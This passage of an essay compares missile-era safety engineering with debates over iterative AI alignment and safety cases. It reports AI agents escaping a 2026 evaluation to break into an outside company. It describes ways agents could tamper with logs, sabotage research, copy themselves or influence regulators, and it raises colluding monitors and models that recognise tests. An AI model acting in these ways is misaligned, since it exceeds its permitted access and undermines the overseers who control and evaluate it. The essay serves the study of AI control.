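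The case shows that analysis can find a hazard in advance, but it doesn't show that AI researchers have the means to do this. An AI agent is more like the launch officers than the relays. Boeing's fault trees left the officers out. The Air Force required orders from two control centers and added a second lock, rather than trying to prove that each officer was trustworthy.

Developers use a similar idea when they set monitors to watch an AI agent. The Fletcher Committee's warning that people in similar surroundings don't act independently applies more strongly here, because two copies of the same model share every weakness that training gave them. If two independent monitors each missed one dangerous act in a hundred, together they would miss one in 10,000. Two copies of one model might miss nearly the same acts, so the second would add almost nothing. *V&V takes on pacing the frontier* discusses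 a proposal to study the conditions under which monitors might collude. Collusion between launch officers was one of the committee's worries.

### Tests that stand in for the real event

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky relies on stand-ins, which the missile programs used constantly. They fired engines on the ground and flew the X-17 to do research for the nose cone. These were the kind of bounded, survivable tests that *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* calls for.

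The stand-ins for flight worked to the extent that they reproduced the physics that mattered. A test stand reproduced heat and thrust but not always pogo vibration. AI researchers use less capable systems as stand-ins for much more capable ones. Barak is optimistic because he expects the stronger systems to be scaled-up versions of the weaker ones. Wentworth and Yudkowsky doubt that the similarity will last through the change that matters most, from a system that people can stop to one that they can't. Experiments can measure how well a safety method carries over from one generation of models to the next, but there will be no earlier example of that final change.

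A test or simulation can also become the real event by accident. Leveson describes a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required, and fired what he thought was a dummy missile. The software calculated that an antenna was in the way and fired a live missile from a better position instead. Nothing had malfunctioned. She also describes an analysis of missile defence in 2005, illustrating its findings with a fictional system. In that system, for a brief period after a change from simulators to live interceptors, the computer could send a launch station a command meant for a test.

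### What missiles had that AI lacks

Missile builders could look up much of what they needed to know about metals, fuels and electrical circuits. They still shaped combustion chambers largely by trial, but they arrived at the blunt nose cone by calculation. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what aims a given training process will produce.

Missiles could also be divided into separate components. A designer could give a relay a specification, test it separately and find out what else used its power supply. Kroll and colleagues point out that treating a large AI model as one component hides the vast collection of data, inputs and human decisions inside it. An engineer can't draw an AND gate between two parts of a model unless someone has identified the parts and shown that they fail independently. Configuration control is easier to apply to AI, because developers can record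 exactly which version of a model they tested. But a change to a deployed agent's tools, instructions or users may also alter what it does.

The most important difference between missiles and AI agents is that missiles had no interest in the outcome of a test. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies Leveson's diagrams of control to AI and finds that AI agents can "act back" on the people and organisations supposed to control them. An agent could tamper with the logs its developers read, sabotage research, copy itself elsewhere or influence regulators. The essay concludes that this may turn safety into a security problem, in which engineers must expect an opponent. The security problems in missile programs came from people.

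### What a corrected history offers each side

The record gives supporters of iterative design a better precedent than the standard account does. Atlas D went from three explosions in a row to mostly successful flights within a year, compared with fifty years in Barak's aviation example. Progress was probably this fast because the faults were common and so showed up quickly. Configuration control and ground testing made each failure more informative, which suggests that developers can learn more from each iteration as well as iterate more often.

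If Downer is right that airliners owe their safety to basic designs that hardly changed for decades, their record offers little reassurance about AI, because developers replace their models every few months. Barak adds that there will be no clear gap between the arrival of expert-level AI researchers and the wide deployment of powerful agents, so no one will have time to finish alignment research first. The missile programs called this overlap of development and deployment concurrency, and it left the Air Force with faults to correct in missiles already in silos.

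Opponents of iterative design can no longer claim that missile engineers tried it and gave it up. They can still cite the launch-control case and the statistical point behind it, that no feasible number of safe years could have proved Minuteman's safety in advance. They can also cite the Fletcher Committee's complaint that a tight schedule had made officers reluctant to recommend safety changes. That complaint is fairer evidence than the Atlas explosions for the view that AI companies will skip precautions under competitive pressure.

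### Pauses and safety cases in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training. In September it said that safety cases should come before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

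Again, OpenAI does not make the comparison with missiles. The break-in most resembles the Atlas F losses, which also happened during exercises. It harmed an outside company, but people saw it, survived it and changed their practice because of it. This supports the view that AI failures can serve as warnings before the worst happens. It also supports the view that testing is itself dangerous, because the agents got out of an evaluation that was supposed to contain them. A single event can't decide between the two views, and developers would know more if they knew how many similar attempts had gone unnoticed.

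OpenAI followed the fly-fix-fly pattern when it paused, changed its safeguards and resumed. The Air Force also made corrections after the first Atlas F explosion, but three more missiles exploded for other reasons. Whether OpenAI has further failures too depends on whether its changes dealt with one route out of a test or with why agents look for such routes.

The September statement is closer to the standard account than most of what the missile programs did. After an accident, OpenAI called for an argument before training a model. Textbooks wrongly give the same order of events for Atlas F. Asking for the argument before training, and not only before release, implies that training can be hazardous even if no customer ever uses the model.

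A safety case is only as good as the knowledge behind it. Minuteman's analysts could write a convincing one about a decoder but a much weaker one about the officers. An AI company would have to say what could go wrong in a model that did not yet exist, using evidence from earlier models and from tests that the new model might recognise as tests. Contractors showed that people can meet such requirements only on paper. Evidence that a safety case affects decisions would be, for example, a training run that OpenAI delayed or redesigned because its engineers could not complete the case. Evidence of that kind was missing for the 1962 missile safety specification.
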